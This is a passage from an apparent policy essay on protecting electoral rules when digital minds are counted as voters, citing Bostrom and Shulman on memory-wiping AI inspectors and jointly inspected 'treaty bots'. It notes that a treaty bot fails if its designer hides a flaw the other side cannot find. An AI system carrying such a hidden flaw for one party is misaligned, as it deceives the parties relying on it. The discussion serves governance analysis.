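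Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to monitor what happens inside privately owned computers. They suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to the machine, report only whether a crime was occurring, and then discard its memory of everything else. Its code could be public, so companies and their critics could examine it. Such an inspector would protect trade secrets better than a human could, but a government would still have to be willing to order the inspection.

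### Enforcing a rule against those who profit

Once the host state has 80 of 100 seats, it can repeal nearly any of these rules by an ordinary vote. The legislature would therefore have to adopt them before it counts any digital minds, while neither state knows which will host more. Putting a rule in the constitution makes it harder to repeal, but only if the votes needed to change it do not depend on the count. In the United States, an amendment must be ratified by three-quarters of the states, each with one vote regardless of population.

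Enforcement is more likely when the people harmed by a violation can act on their own. A Delaware shareholder can ask a court to review a disputed election of directors without the managers' consent. The Reduction Clause gave no one a comparable right, and the recent suit failed because the plaintiffs could not prove that they would have gained a seat. A rule that excludes every controlled instance would make that proof much easier. If the census counted them anyway, the other state could show by subtraction that it had lost 30 seats.

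The states could also build an enforcer together. Bostrom and Shulman imagine "treaty bots," AI systems that two parties who distrust each other design to carry out an agreement and that both can inspect. They note that this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other cannot find. The host state, with the AI companies inside its borders, would probably be the more skilled side. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the weaker party should then design the system, if it can, and the stronger one should inspect it.

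Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to preserve the agreed rules, including protections for humans. Those minds could outvote anyone who tried to change those rules. But whoever designed them would choose the opinions of most voters, which is the power that the other rules are meant to keep from a controller. The plan would be safer if rival parties designed the minds jointly and no single company could retrain them afterward.
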